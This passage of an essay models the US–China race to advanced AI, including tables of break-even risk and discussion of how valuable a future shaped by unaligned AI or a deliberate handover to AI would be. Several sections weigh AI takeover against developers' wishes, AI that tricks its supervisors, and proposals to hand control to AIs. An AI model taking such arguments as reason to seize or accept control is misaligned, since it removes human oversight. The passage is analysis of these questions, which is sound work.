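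If the rival's future is worth 0.6, the gain from winning is 0.22. It would be 0.4 if an American victory guaranteed democratic control. Allowing for the chance that it doesn't lowers the average value of an American victory by 18 percent, but it lowers the gain from winning by 45 percent, because the rival's future is still worth 0.6.

The table shows how much depends on the assumptions. It keeps the value of the rival's future at 0.6 and uses the earlier example, in which racing raises the chance of winning from 50 to 80 percent and the baseline risk of disaster is 10 percent.

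| If America wins | V_O | Gain from winning | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic control is certain | 1 | 0.40 | 12 points |
| 60% democratic, 30% small group, 10% company | 0.82 | 0.22 | 7.7 points |
| 40% democratic, 50% small group, 10% company | 0.72 | 0.12 | 4.7 points |
| 60%, 30% and 10%, but rule by a small group is worth 0 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 2.9 points |

The value of rule by a small group is probably the hardest of these numbers to estimate. Tom Davidson, who studies AI-enabled coups, has argued that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover.

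The value of the rival's future is also an average over possible outcomes. A value of 0.6 for China could come from a 20 percent chance of a more open government worth 0.9, a 70 percent chance of continued Party rule worth 0.6 and a 10 percent chance of a personal dictatorship worth 0. It would be unfair to average over every way America could go wrong while assuming that China would stay exactly as it is, or to compare American democracy at its best with a Chinese dictatorship at its worst.

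The last row of the table may be unfair, because if rule by a small American group is worth nothing, rule by a small Chinese group may be worth nothing too, and V_R should also fall. Suppose a democratic future is worth 1 and rule by a small group is worth 0.5 in either country. If the chance of rule by a small group is 30 percent after an American victory and 80 percent after a Chinese one, V_O is 0.85 and V_R is 0.6. The gain from winning is 0.25, which is the 50-point difference in those chances multiplied by the 0.5 lost when a small group takes over. On these assumptions, someone who wants America to win should also care about protecting American democracy, because both make rule by a small group less likely.

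Racing could also change the mixture. A secret crash programme run by the president and a few officials might be more likely to win, but it would also make it easier for them to keep power. Suppose that winning gives America the 60-30-10 mixture if it doesn't race and the 40-50-10 mixture if it does. Without racing, the expected value of the future is 0.9 × (0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5 × 0.6), or about 0.64. With racing, it is 0.9 × (0.8 × 0.72 + 0.2 × 0.6), or about 0.63, even if racing adds no risk of disaster. If America could race without making a seizure of power more likely, the value would be about 0.70.

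## How good a future shaped by AI systems' own values would be

In most of the calculations so far, disaster has a value of zero, which is right for a disaster that leaves the universe empty. But AI systems that escaped human control would probably use the universe's resources themselves, and some of what they did might be good. They would then be another rival that, like China, might use the future in some of the same ways as one's own side.

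### When an unaligned AI might be a good successor

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, discussed this possibility in a 2018 essay. He calls an AI aligned if it tries to do what its operators want. Building aligned AI is the obvious way to a good future, but an AI with its own aims might also use the stars well, and Christiano considered this a plausible plan B.

He calls an AI a "good successor" if he would rather give it control than accept a gamble with a 90 percent chance of aligned AI and a 10 percent chance of extinction. The future it shaped would therefore have to be at least nine tenths as good as one shaped by aligned AI. He guessed, very tentatively, that plan B would recover about 25 percent of the expected value that people would lose by building unaligned AI. He said more thought could move the figure to zero or above 90 percent.

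Christiano distinguishes whether an AI matters morally from whether it wants good things. A conscious AI might deserve kindness and still want to fill galaxies with something worthless. Its values matter more for the long-run future because they determine what happens to everything else. People who expect to be happy with whatever AI does often compare it to a child, but Christiano thinks a company is just as good a comparison. An automated PepsiCo might spread through space maximising profit or some distorted version of it. Developers could also make such a system seem very sympathetic, so people's sympathy for it would be a poor guide.

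He nevertheless thinks that some unaligned AIs would be good successors, and he defends this with a thought experiment. Suppose people evolved a civilisation inside a computer and tested whether it would hand its own world to a civilisation like itself rather than risk extinction. If it passed, they would give it control of the real world. If every decent civilisation did this, each would give up its own world but receive another, and none would have to risk trying to align an AI.

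Christiano knows that nobody could carry out this plan. He means it to show that a good successor is possible, and it does. But one reader objected that we would trust the simulated civilisation only because we expected its values to resemble ours. On this view, an unaligned AI is a good successor when it has turned out more or less aligned by accident. The objection seems right, but it leaves open how closely the AI's values must resemble ours and how often ordinary training would produce such values.

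### The argument that AI futures would be about as good

In 2024 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that, for a total utilitarian, a future shaped by unaligned AI is not clearly worse than one shaped by humans. Total utilitarians want as much wellbeing as possible, regardless of which species has it.

Barnett first argues that unaligned AIs would probably be conscious. Many people believe octopuses and humans are both conscious, although their last common ancestor was a flatworm living more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved separately in such different nervous systems, it is unlikely to be a rare accident. Several leading theories also explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, and a computer could copy that processing. A conscious AI with a silly goal could still enjoy achieving it. Barnett doesn't think wanting a luxury watch is much nobler than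 wanting a paperclip, but satisfying either desire might be good for whoever has it.

Developers train AIs largely on human writing, so even unaligned AIs would share many human concepts, and their values might differ from ours without being random. Human values also set a fairly low standard for comparison. Few people are utilitarians, and hardly anyone wants to create new conscious beings for their own sake, apart from having children. Many people would preserve wilderness even if it could be replaced with data centres full of happy minds.

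Barnett expects people who controlled aligned AI to spend most of their resources on themselves and their families. The number of conscious AIs would then depend mainly on whether conscious workers were cheaper than unconscious ones, which would probably be similar in an AI-run economy. He concludes that alignment could be good, bad or roughly neutral for total utilitarians. He still supports alignment work, because people alive now would much prefer to survive.

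If he is right, an AI takeover could be about as good as a victory for either country, at least to an impartial total utilitarian. V_F could even exceed V_O if the AIs were numerous and happy and the alternative were a small human population keeping the universe for itself.

### Value made on purpose

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disagreed with Barnett about where the value would come from. He expects nearly all of it to come from people or AIs who deliberately try to create it. He thinks economic activity might produce some happy minds as a by-product, but a project designed to produce them would create far more, and they would be far happier.

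Such a project wouldn't need majority support. Suppose people who control 10 percent of resources reflect carefully and want to do as much good as possible, while the rest compete for status. The status seekers might bid mostly for famous land on Earth or the prettiest stars, so the altruists could buy distant computing power cheaply.

Barnett answered that an AI that gave itself an intensely good experience would add as much value as one that gave the experience to somebody else. Greenblatt agreed that motives don't matter in themselves, but thought that selfish beings would be inefficient at creating value, because ten billion people, however happy they made themselves, could not match a project that created as many happy beings as possible. He also doubted that current training methods would produce AIs that cared about their own experiences at all.

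Suppose each unit of resources produces 1 unit of value when it goes to ordinary consumption and 100 when it goes to deliberate effort. If people devote a tenth of their resources to deliberate effort, the average is 10.9. An AI civilisation that made no such effort would average 1, or about 9 percent of the human figure. Devoting 2 percent of its resources to the effort would raise that to 27 percent. But if deliberate effort were only twice as productive as consumption, an AI civilisation that made none would still produce 91 percent as much value as the human one. So Barnett's conclusion is reasonable if good experiences are all about equally good, and Greenblatt's follows if the best uses of resources are far better than ordinary ones.

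The AIs might also make a deliberate effort but aim it at the wrong thing. Greenblatt suggested that two agents both trying to create good experiences could easily differ a hundredfold in how much value each achieved by the other's standards. He expects thoughtful humans to end up much closer to his own views than AIs would. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that humans would converge on anything so specific. If they are right, humans have less of an advantage over AIs.

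Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, offered a model in which humans do better even without converging. It assumes a million possible sets of values that use human moral concepts. Humans hold some of them, and unaligned AIs hold a random selection. Shah's own values are among the human sets, but we don't know whether any AI holds them. If humans and AIs each hold 10,000 sets in equal shares, Shah's values get one part in 10,000 of the human future and, on average, one part in a million of the AI future. The human future is therefore a hundred times better by his values.

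The model depends on the AIs' values being a random draw. If AIs learned their values from human writing, popular human values would probably be common among them too, and the ratio would be much smaller. But the model does show that human futures can have an advantage even if most humans aren't utilitarians, because a small minority that certainly exists can be worth more than a larger one that may not exist.

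### Putting numbers on it

In an earlier exchange with Barnett, in 2023, Greenblatt valued a universe run by aliens at 50 to 90 percent of one under human control, and a universe run by AIs that had taken over at 10 to 30 percent. He presented these as rough personal judgments and said he had spent about a day thinking about the comparison.

Greenblatt preferred aliens to AIs, even though AIs learn from human writing and aliens have never met us. Barnett called this view "bizarre". Greenblatt argued that aliens would be in much the same position as humans, because they would have evolved, formed societies and had to decide what to do with advanced technology. For comparison, he imagined an AI that spent the equivalent of 100 million years predicting low-quality text, and that its developers then selected for getting results, including by tricking its supervisors. He expected real training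 to go somewhat better. Barnett replied that evolution and social life also reward deception, so an alien might be just as ruthless.

Barnett's own figures were similar. If aligned AI built the next day was worth 100 percent, he put unaligned AI built the next day at 15 percent. He valued aligned AI built a hundred years later at only 50 percent, because he cares a lot about people alive today, and most of them would be dead by then. An impartial valuer can't use these numbers directly, but they show that someone can think an AI takeover would destroy most of the value and still oppose a long delay.

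### Whether a human takeover would be worse

In rough notes from January 2025, Tom Davidson argues that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover. He first compares an AI with a randomly chosen person. Current chatbots are more patient, honest and selfless than most people. Developers can reward good behaviour and monitor a system's actions and, to some extent, its reasoning, whereas evolution and ordinary life often reward people for selfishness and cruelty. An AI of roughly human ability might therefore live up to human moral standards better than most humans do.

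But the AIs or people who seize power would not be a random sample. An AI seizing power against its developers' wishes is evidence that they failed to give it good values, and a person seizing power is evidence that the person is unusually ambitious or ruthless. Davidson accepts that both are bad signs, and that the AI case may be worse.

Suppose that 90 percent of AI systems are well-meaning and would create a future worth 0.8, while 10 percent are misaligned and would create one worth 0.1. Suppose also that 90 percent of powerful people would create a future worth 0.6, while 10 percent are ruthless and would create one worth 0.2. The average AI would then create a future worth 0.73, and the average powerful person one worth 0.56. If only misaligned AIs ever take over, the average for AIs that take over falls to 0.1. If ruthless people are nine times as likely as other powerful people to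 seize power, half of those who seize it are ruthless, and their average falls only to 0.4.

The order changes again if well-meaning AIs sometimes take over too, perhaps to prevent a war. If misaligned AIs were nine times as likely to take over as well-meaning ones, the AI score would be 0.45, slightly better than the human one. In 2023, Greenblatt regarded a successful AI takeover as strong evidence that developers had failed to create the values they wanted. Barnett disagreed, partly because "takeover" could describe anything from a violent coup to smart people having a lot of influence. Greenblatt's inference is more convincing when the takeover is a coup against the system's own developers.

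How a future could be bad matters, as well as how good it would be on average. A dictator could be vengeful or sadistic, while an AI probably wouldn't be unless someone had trained it to be. But a selfish dictator is human, and might later become curious about how to do good, or have more resources than selfish desires could use up. An AI with alien goals might always have a use for more resources.

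If Davidson is right, some victories for one's own side are worse than some AI takeovers. In the earlier mixture of American outcomes, rule by a small group was worth 0.5. If it were worth only 0.2, the middle of Greenblatt's range for an AI takeover, V_O would fall from 0.82 to 0.73.

### Why most minds might leave nothing of value

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expect V_F to be close to zero, but not because they care only about humans. On the book's website, in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities*, they say they would welcome a universe full of strange minds and want humanity to build superintelligence eventually, after people understand it much better.

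A cosmopolitan outlook values many kinds of beings and ways of life, but most possible minds wouldn't share it. A mind without it would have no reason to leave resources for anyone else. If the first superintelligence were such a mind, it could prevent every other civilisation in its part of the universe from existing. People who want variety therefore can't give all the power to a mind that doesn't value it.

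Soares illustrates this with a parable in which an AI kills everyone and covers the galaxies with puppet shows. The human-like puppets perform dances that satisfy drives the AI picked up in training. The shows are endlessly complex and no two are alike, but neither the puppets nor the AI feel anything. An AI could therefore have complicated goals, learned from humans, and still create nothing of value.

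The parable is a good reason not to infer value from complexity, or from the mere fact that an AI learned from human data, but it is weaker evidence about how likely the outcome is. Most possible minds aren't cosmopolitan, but we can infer little from that about the minds developers will build, just as we can't conclude that aeroplanes won't fly because most possible arrangements of metal don't. Barnett expects training on human writing to produce values reasonably close to human ones, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to produce distorted drives that resemble ours only on the surface.

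V_F could also be negative. Pain seems to have evolved because it is useful for guiding behaviour, and an indifferent AI might build vast numbers of worker minds that could suffer, if that made them work better. A 5 percent chance of a future worth −3 would lower an estimate of V_F from 0.2 to 0.04.

### What a better disaster does to the case for racing

The break-even risk in the running example assumed that disaster was worth nothing. When it is worth V_F, the formula becomes

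x = (1 − r)(p₁ − p₀)(1 − b) / (b + p₁(1 − b) − V_F)

A positive V_F changes only the denominator, making it smaller because a disaster no longer destroys all of the future's value. The baseline risk is still 10 percent, and racing still raises the chance of winning from 50 to 80 percent.

| Value after disaster (V_F) | Break-even risk, b = 0.9 | Break-even risk, b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.8 points | 9.6 points |
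| 0 | 2.8 points | 15 points |
| 0.2 | 3.5 points | 19 points |
| 0.6 | 7.1 points | 45 points |

The case for racing is weaker if a rival's future would resemble one's own, but stronger if an AI future would too. This second effect is modest at Greenblatt's figures. With b = 0.9, raising V_F from 0.1 to 0.3 raises the break-even risk from 3.1 to 4 points. The effect is large only for someone closer to Barnett's 2024 position. With b = 0.5 and V_F = 0.6, an AI takeover would be better than a rival's victory, and racing would be worthwhile even if it added 40 points of risk.

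The break-even risk depends on the enmity, e, which is how bad losing to the rival is compared with disaster. In general, e = (V_O − V_R) / (V_O − V_F). With b = 0.9, e is 0.1 if disaster is worth nothing and 0.25 if disaster is worth 0.6.

This creates a problem for some arguments that the American and Chinese futures would be alike. Someone might put b at 0.99 because they think all intelligent beings eventually discover what is good. The same reasoning applies to AI systems, so V_F should be high too. If it is 0.9, the break-even risk is 2.8 points, the same as with b = 0.9 and a worthless disaster, because the rival's future and the AI's are both ten times closer in value to one's own, which leaves the enmity unchanged.

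A strong argument against racing requires reasons to expect similarity that apply to China but not to AI. Shared human biology and the ordinary wants of people in both countries are such reasons, but they mostly suggest that humans would live alike, not that the two winners would use distant resources alike. Moorhouse and MacAskill's doubt that all humans, and only humans, would converge therefore makes it harder to justify setting both b near 1 and V_F near 0.

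Someone can hold both views without relying on convergence if they think that the two governments are equally likely to allow a long period of reflection and that an AI that had taken over would be much less likely to. Then b is close to 1 because neither country has an advantage, and V_F is low because takeover usually ends the search for better values.

### Extinction and loss of control

"Disaster" has so far covered extinction and loss of human control, and these can have very different values:

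- Everyone dies and no AI civilisation follows, as might happen after a war or an engineered pandemic.
- Everyone dies and AI systems settle the universe.
- People survive, perhaps very comfortably, while AI systems decide what happens to nearly everything else.

A linear valuer would see the last two outcomes as almost equally good if the AIs used distant space the same way in both, because the survivors would be a tiny part of the total.

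The three outcomes look very different to someone who thinks value has a low ceiling. Suppose, as before, that an American future is worth 0.8 and a Chinese one 0.7, because both give people pleasant lives. A future in which AI systems took control but kept people safe and content might be worth 0.6. Losing to China would then be half as bad as losing control to AI, and the break-even risk would be 15 points. If the AI killed everyone and created nothing, the break-even risk would be about 3.5 points.

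A reader of Christiano's essay pointed out that if other intelligent life might arise within reach, an expansionist AI with worthless goals would be worse than a nuclear war that killed everyone, because the AI would keep the aliens out. Suppose aliens would eventually use a tenth of the available resources, and would use them 70 percent as well as we would. Human extinction would then be 7 percent as good as a future in which we used all the resources, while the AI takeover would be worth nothing.

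It therefore matters which risk racing adds. A greater danger of war between the United States and China mostly raises the chance of the first outcome. Careless AI development mostly raises the chance of the other two, which could be better or worse than the first.

### Handing over on purpose

People might also give AI systems control deliberately. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) distinguishes people who would accept human extinction if something better replaced us from "handoverists", who want humanity to survive with a benevolent AI directing its future. A successful handover would count as part of V_O or V_R, because the winner would have chosen it.

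*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) makes one of the fullest cases for eventually letting AIs make most high-stakes decisions, provided that they reflect on moral questions and change their values in response to good arguments. The pseudonymous blogger wrote it as a personal guest post while a visiting scholar at Forethought.

The essay compares three kinds of future. In the best, people use resources according to the correct moral view. In the second, they follow a compromise among reasonable views, and in the third, nobody aims at anything in particular. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that the second is worth less than a tenth of the first, and the third less than a tenth of the second. Human control would probably lead to the third, because most people rarely think about what would do the most good and often ignore moral advice they don't like. On these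 guesses, if there is a correct moral view, an ordinary human future would be worth less than 1 percent of the best one.

The handover would have to wait until people had strong evidence that the AIs weren't hiding their motives. The AIs would also need to be good at philosophy, have stable preferences and have a record of sound decisions on smaller matters, such as running a company. To prevent one company from building its own interests into the system, governments could require AIs from several companies to agree on a plan. That would help less if the companies had trained their AIs on similar data, since the AIs might then make the same mistakes.

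In one version, humans would keep the solar system and reflective AIs would direct the rest. This trade is appealing because people who care mainly about life near Earth would lose very little, and people whose values scale linearly with resources would get almost everything they wanted. It could still fail if the AIs' plans for distant galaxies horrified people, and Bentham's Bulldog accepts that they might.

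This proposal does not support a high V_F, because it includes the claim that giving a misaligned AI control would be extremely bad. It mainly affects b. If a handover of this kind is worth 1, any other human victory is worth 0.01, and the chance of a handover is 20 percent after an American victory and 10 percent after a Chinese one, then b is about a half. If both countries were equally likely to make such a handover, b would be 1, however different their governments were on Earth.

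### The dispute at the AI companies

The idea became a public dispute in November 2026. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once it was safe. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, and it cited Amodei's earlier remark that people would want to hand decisions to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly opposed giving up human control.

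Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). He distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it finish a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, and said that society should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency. Axios stood by its report. *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) argues that other leaders at Anthropic have supported handover more explicitly, and cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community favours it.

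Amodei's distinction is clear for a single task but less clear for thousands. If AI systems designed the drugs, ran the companies and drafted the laws, people could keep formal authority but decide very little. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said in a lecture that many people in the industry agree that something like this is inevitable, but not that it is good (The Harvard Crimson, 2026, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*).

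Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, says he knows of no alternative to handing control to AI systems that is better and would last, except not building superintelligence at all. If that is right, a victory for either country would probably end with AI systems in charge, and its value would depend on how carefully the winner had chosen them. Suppose an American winner hurried so much that it had a 20 percent chance of handing over to unready systems, leading to a future worth 0.2. Even if its other futures were all worth 1, V_O would be 0.84, less than the 0.9 that a more patient rival would achieve in the running example.

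## Whether doubt about one's own side's values makes one risk-averse

An American winner could hand control to the wrong AI systems, fall under the rule of a few people, or want the wrong things. Someone who takes these possibilities seriously may feel that nobody should bet the whole future on one side. They might rather give each country half of space than let the two race for all of it.

This looks like risk aversion, a preference for a safe option over a gamble that is at least as good on average. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, gives the example of choosing between $49 for certain and a coin toss for $100. Anyone who wants as many dollars as possible on average must toss the coin, but a risk-averse person may take the $49. Similarly, a linear valuer wants the future to contain as much value as possible on average. Doubt about one's own side's values can't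 change that by itself, although it can in combination with other things.

### How doubt shrinks the prize

If a future is worth 1 when the winner has good values and 0 when it doesn't, someone who is sure that their own side has good values and the rival doesn't would value winning rather than losing at 1. Someone who gives their own side a 60 percent chance of good values and the rival a 50 percent chance would value it at 0.1, which makes b about 0.83. In the running example, the break-even risk falls from 34 points to 4.7.

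The doubter will therefore refuse many risks that the confident person would accept, and may look timid. But both weigh risks in the same way, and the doubter expects to gain less from winning. Similarly, refusing to pay $20 for a lottery ticket that is worth $2 on average doesn't show that someone is risk-averse.

General pessimism about powerful people can make racing slightly more attractive. For example, someone might initially value their own side's future at 90 percent and the rival's at 80 percent, then read a lot of history and cut both estimates by 30 points. The gap is still 10 points, but the break-even risk rises from 3.1 points to 4.7 because a disaster would now destroy less value. Doubt makes racing less attractive only if it lowers the value of one's own side's future by a larger proportion than the rival's.

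### Why doubt alone is not enough

Compare a split, in which one's own side gets a share x of all resources and the rival gets the rest, with a gamble in which one's own side has a chance x of getting everything. Let v_O and v_R be what the two futures would actually turn out to be worth. Nobody knows these numbers, but their averages are V_O and V_R. For a linear valuer, the expected values are

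Split: E[x·v_O + (1 − x)·v_R] = x·V_O + (1 − x)·V_R

Gamble: x·E[v_O] + (1 − x)·E[v_R] = x·V_O + (1 − x)·V_R

Splitting the future so that one's own side gets a share x has the same expected value as a gamble that gives it everything with probability x and gives the rival everything otherwise. This holds for every x, however uncertain one is about v_O and v_R, the values of a future controlled by one's own side and by the rival. For example, suppose one's own side has a 60 percent chance of using the future well and the rival has a 50 percent chance. If a good future is worth 1 and a bad one 0, an even split and a coin toss for everything are both worth 0.55 in expectation.

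The split does narrow the range of results. If the two sides' values are independent, the coin toss has a 45 percent chance of producing nothing, while the split has a 20 percent chance of producing nothing and a 50 percent chance of producing half. This would appeal only to someone who was already risk-averse.

The proof assumes that winning is not evidence about the winner's values, which could be false. If America could win only by silencing its critics, an American victory might be worth 0.5 instead of 0.6, and the coin toss would be worth 0.5 too. A linear valuer would then prefer the split because it had the higher expected value, not because it was safer.

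Comparing options by expected value also requires that the averages exist. In *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, Wilkinson argues that our evidence may support a probability distribution for the value of the future that has no average. This can happen when extreme outcomes, good and bad, don't become unlikely fast enough as they become more extreme. Someone who relied on expected value alone would then have to say that no real option is better than any other. That would be a serious problem for linear valuers, but it wouldn't give them a reason to prefer splits to gambles.

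Some doubt is about morality itself. A person might know exactly what a government would do with a galaxy and still be unsure whether it would be good. The best-known theory of how to decide in such cases, Maximize Expected Choiceworthiness, ranks options by their average score across moral theories, weighted by how likely each theory is. In Baker's example, someone who could tell a lie to avoid a little awkwardness gives Kantian ethics a one-third chance of being right and utilitarianism two thirds. If honesty scores 10 under Kantian ethics and 1 under utilitarianism, and lying scores −100 and 2, honesty averages 4 and lying −32. Kantian ethics decides the choice, despite being less likely, because the two options' scores differ far more under it.

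This average is also risk-neutral, so the same proof applies. Baker thinks the theory has a serious flaw, because a moral view that is almost certainly false can determine what to do if the stakes are high enough according to that view. The theory's defenders could add risk aversion to avoid this, though Baker doubts that it would work. Any caution would then come from the added rule, not from doubt about values.

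### What half of the future can buy

The proof also assumes that half the resources secure half the value. If a group with good values could get 0.8 of the achievable value with half the resources, control would have diminishing returns. When exactly one side has good values, an even split would then be worth 0.8, while a coin toss for full control would be worth 0.5 on average.

The table applies this to someone who gives their own side a 60 percent chance of good values and the rival 50 percent. The two sides together are worth 1 if both have good values and 0 if neither does.

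| What half the resources secure | Even split | Coin toss for everything | Certain victory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the value | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 of the value, if the sides' values are independent | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 of the value, if the rival's values are good only when one's own side's are | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

In the middle row, the doubter should prefer an even split to certain victory. Someone sure that only their own side had good values would value certain victory at 1 and the split at 0.8, so they would rather race if the chance of winning was above 80 percent and racing added no danger. Doubt can therefore make a person much more willing to share, but only if control has diminishing returns. The effect is stronger if the two sides' values aren't too closely linked, because a second side is useful mainly when it might be right where the first is wrong.

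In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Brian Tomasik (2013), who writes about reducing suffering, explains why half the control of the future might secure more than half the value. He imagines deep ecologists and animal welfarists racing to build the first AGI. The ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them, while the welfarists want to end that suffering even if it means losing most wild habitats. Each side has a 50 percent chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so the race has an expected value of 50 for each.

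The welfarists could instead offer to remove only 60 percent of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that no large animal depends on. They could keep some of every species and add lifelike robots or simulated wildlife that never suffers. Both sides might find this about 60 percent as good as total victory. Each would then get 60 for certain instead of an average of 50.

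The gain exists because each side cares more about some things than others and can look after those first. Someone who had no idea which ideology was right would also prefer the deal, since it would be worth 60 either way. A race, or even a certain victory for either side, would be worth only 50 to them.

Some values don't work like this. If the value of a happy brain grew with the square of its size, a brain made from half the matter in the universe would be worth only a quarter as much as one made from all of it. An even chance of getting everything would then be worth twice as much as a guaranteed half. Tomasik thinks few agents have such values, but any that did would have a reason to race.

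### Who is easy to trade with

Forethought's essay on convergence and compromise, by Moorhouse and MacAskill, describes how much people with different moral views could gain from trade. If most people would be satisfied with a common-sense utopia and a minority were total utilitarians, the majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy, and both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. Other trades might use the same resources for two purposes. People who value only bliss and people who mainly value wisdom could create a society of beings who were very blissful and very wise.

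This kind of trade can give linear valuers diminishing returns even though their own wants never level off, as long as the other side's wants do. For example, a rival ruler who wants monuments and a loyal population near Earth has little use for the billionth galaxy, and might swap it for something closer to Earth. Drexler's case for sharing, by contrast, needed a party's own wants to level off.

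Moorhouse and MacAskill roughly guess that if 1 percent of people had altruistic preferences when the bargaining began, altruists might make up about 10 percent of those who still wanted more resources without limit. If everyone else sold their claims on distant space for little in return, a group with 1 percent of the power could end up with around 10 percent of the galaxies.

The gains are much smaller if both sides' values are linear in resources. The two sides could still share a galaxy if some use of it were nearly ideal by both sets of values, but such a use would rarely exist if both are linear. Even a perfect trade can only double what each side gets from half the resources. To reach 0.8, they would need a use of space that was 80 percent as good as the best use by each side's values.

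Similar values can even make trade harder. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, Annie and Bob both care about worship but follow different gods, while Claudia cares about the environment. Annie can probably gain more by trading with Claudia than with Bob, because no act of worship serves both gods. American and Chinese leaders who each wanted to fill space with their own civilisation might be in Annie and Bob's position. The share of the value that someone with half of space could secure therefore depends on what the owner of the other half wants. It might be 0.8, but it could easily be closer to 0.5.

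### Goods that many people want a little

Jointly funding moral public goods is another way to get more than half the value from half the control, and it works best when people's values are linear. Paul Christiano introduced the term "moral public good" for something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, but that nobody wants enough to pay for alone. *Moral public goods* (Christiano 2020) gives the example of rich nobles who care very little about peasants. No noble would give much away alone, but all of them might support a heavy tax to help the peasants, because each noble's payment would be matched by all the others'.

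Forethought's 2026 article applies this to distant galaxies. A million people each own one galaxy, and can fill it either with happy copies of themselves or with something everyone values, such as flourishing civilisations. Each person values copies of themselves a thousand times as much as the shared good, and doesn't care about copies of anyone else. Without an agreement, they all make copies. If they agree to produce the shared good instead, each person gives up one galaxy of copies and gets a million galaxies of something they value a thousandth as much, so the result is worth a thousand times more to each of them.

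The number of people who share space is crucial. If two dictators owned all the galaxies and had the same preferences, cooperation would only double what each got for giving up copies, which is far too little to offset a factor of a thousand. Dividing space between an American ruler and a Chinese one would therefore do almost nothing for moral public goods, while dividing it among a million people who could cooperate might change how they used nearly all of it. This is a stronger reason to spread power within each country than to divide space between the two.

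People might also cooperate only with their fellow citizens. In another of Forethought's examples, people value copies of themselves at 1, the good of their nation at 0.01 and a universal good at 0.0001. If a billion fellow citizens cooperate, the national good is worth 10 million, while the universal good is worth only 1 million even if ten billion people cooperate worldwide. So citizens of both countries might fund national projects across space that an impartial valuer might think were mostly a waste.

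The argument would fail entirely under some preferences. People who learn that a charity is far more effective than they thought rarely give it a much larger share of their income. If they kept spending a fixed share on moral goods, neither cooperation nor a wider division of power would change the total spent on those goods.

Dividing power could even reduce total spending on moral goods if a limited amount of resources is enough to satisfy each person's selfish wants. An appendix to Forethought's article considers people who each need one unit of resources for their selfish wants and spend the rest on moral goods. A dictator would keep one unit, while a million people would keep a million between them, unless cooperation made moral goods attractive enough for people to fund them before their selfish wants.

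Cooperation is also hard to arrange, because everyone would prefer that others contributed. A person might alter their own mind to stop caring about the shared good, so that nobody would ask them to contribute. Forethought doubts that voluntary contracts can solve this and favours governments that tax people to fund what they vote for.

The same article describes how a lone ruler might fund shared goods anyway. If the universe is large enough, it may contain vast numbers of distant agents who make decisions much as the ruler does. A ruler who chose the shared good would have evidence that those agents were choosing it too, and could count their contributions as part of the benefit. If rulers reasoned like this, a single ruler might use space about as well as a million cooperating owners, and sharing power would add little. But few people reason this way now, and a lone ruler might not either.

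### When sharing makes things worse

Trade requires several parties to have power, but that power also lets them threaten one another. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of Bob, who cares a lot about animals, and Alice, who doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of animals unless Bob gives her resources. Whether or not Bob gives in, he will probably think the world would have been better without Alice.

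Carrying out even a few threats could cancel a great deal of the gains from trade. Suppose only one side has good values and a split would otherwise be worth 0.8. If 5 percent of resources went to carrying out threats, and each unit did ten times as much harm as it could have done good, the split would be worth only 0.3. For the person with 60 and 50 percent chances, an even split would then be worth 0.45, and a coin toss for everything would again be better, at 0.55.

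Even threats that nobody carried out could do damage, because people with good values might be less willing to make threats and could lose resources to those who made them. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this problem is important but say they haven't looked deeply into it. There is little public work on it because researchers are reluctant to publish explanations of how threats work, which could make threats more common. Anyone who puts the value of half the control at 0.8 is therefore assuming that something would prevent most threats, and nobody knows how likely that is.

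### Learning before lock-in

Doubt has a more direct effect when there is still time to learn. Suppose the winner must decide whether to fill distant galaxies with digital minds or leave them empty, and the right choice is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. A winner who is 60 percent sure of the answer can expect 0.6 from deciding now. If a period of study would identify the right answer 90 percent of the time, waiting is worth 0.9. Waiting would still be better unless it carried more than a one in three chance of disaster.

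A person who was 95 percent sure from the start would gain nothing from the same study, because they would keep their opinion even if the result went against it. In this case, doubt does make a linear valuer cautious. The doubter refuses an irreversible choice that the confident person would make, and does so only because refusing raises the expected value.

This favours delay more than it favours sharing. A single winner could also wait, study and change course, and V_O would be higher if the winner were likely to do so. Sharing control helps only if a second independent power makes mistakes easier to notice or correct.

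Persuasion might make an even split more valuable. Suppose that when exactly one side has good values, there is a 40 percent chance that it persuades the other side before lock-in, a 20 percent chance that the side with bad values persuades it, and a 40 percent chance that neither changes. An even split is then worth 0.6 in such cases, even without trade. For the person who gives their own side a 60 percent chance of having good values and the rival a 50 percent chance, the split is worth 0.60 overall, as much as certain victory for a side that would never change its mind. If bad ideas were as persuasive as good ones, persuasion would add nothing to the value of a split.

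The timing of a bargain also matters. People who still lack ordinary comforts can get much of what they want from things that would satisfy anyone. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that once the same people are extremely rich, they may only have desires with no natural limit left to bargain over. Waiting could therefore improve everyone's understanding but make it harder to satisfy them all.

### Caution as a principle

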